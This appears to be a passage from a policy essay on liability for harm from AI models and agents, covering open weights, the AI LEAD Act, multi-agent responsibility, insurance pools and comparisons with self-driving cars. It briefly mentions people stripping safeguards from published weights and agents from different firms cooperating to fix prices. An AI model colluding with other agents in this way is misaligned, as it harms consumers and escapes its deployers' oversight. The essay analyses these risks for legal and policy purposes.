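A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot take them back, and anyone can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests that Congress consider strict liability for harm from the malicious use of published or stolen weights, or a duty to keep weights secure. Strict liability would give developers a strong reason to test a model before publishing it. It could also stop them from releasing useful free models, since a developer that earns nothing from a model could not cover the cost of a single serious misuse.

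The AI LEAD Act relies more on the business that uses the model. If the developer is abroad and beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer can be liable in its place. An American company that downloads a Chinese model would therefore have a reason to test it. The strict liability provision would not cover harm caused solely by a substantial modification that the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate. Developers would probably argue that removing a model's safeguards is such a modification, but a court might say that they should have anticipated it because many people do it.

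Responsibility is harder to trace when several agents interact. Blycha and colleagues give the example of agents from different organisations that cooperate to fix prices. Existing technical standards can establish that an agent had permission to connect to a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Krook describes agents that hire people through online platforms, so that a worker may carry out one step of a crime without knowing its purpose. A reasonable starting point is to hold each deployer liable for its own agent, and to hold deployers jointly liable if nobody can separate the harm that each agent caused. Workers who unknowingly contribute to a crime should not be liable.

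Liability for deliberate misuse is easier to assign in one respect, because a user who tells an agent to break into a bank has the intent that criminal law requires. The user should pay first, but may be anonymous or have no money. If the user's liability cleared the developer completely, the developer would have little financial reason to make misuse difficult. A developer should be liable for foreseeable misuse that a reasonable safeguard would have prevented, but not for every crime that a determined person commits with its product.

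No rule about damages can fully compensate victims when the harm exceeds the combined assets and insurance of everyone responsible. Punitive damages for smaller incidents may help deter such harm, but they do not create a fund for its victims. The United States addressed a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. Under current law, operators of large reactors must carry insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool. In exchange, the law limits their total liability. A pool for AI developers would pay victims more reliably, but a similar limit on liability would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful. For risks on this scale, a power to block unsafe releases could prevent harm that damages could not cover.

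### Where cars are a poor guide

An AI agent can usually stop and wait for its supervisor to think before it does something irreversible, such as deleting a database, while a car cannot do this in the middle of a motorway whenever it is unsure. Human supervision can therefore work better for agents than for cars, and an agent's developer has less excuse for giving a person two seconds to prevent irreversible harm.

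The deployer also matters more for AI agents than for cars, because a car comes with its brakes and sensors installed, while a business decides which accounts and files its agent can use. A rule that puts nearly all liability on the manufacturer may suit cars, but it would give deployers of agents little incentive to take some of the cheapest precautions.

Insurers can also rely on most car crashes being independent of each other. Suppose 1,000 businesses use the same agent, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totaling $1 million. If they all come from one flaw in the shared model, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then owe $100 million at once. The average annual cost is the same, but an insurer that had set aside only a few million dollars would fail, and most of the victims would go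 unpaid.
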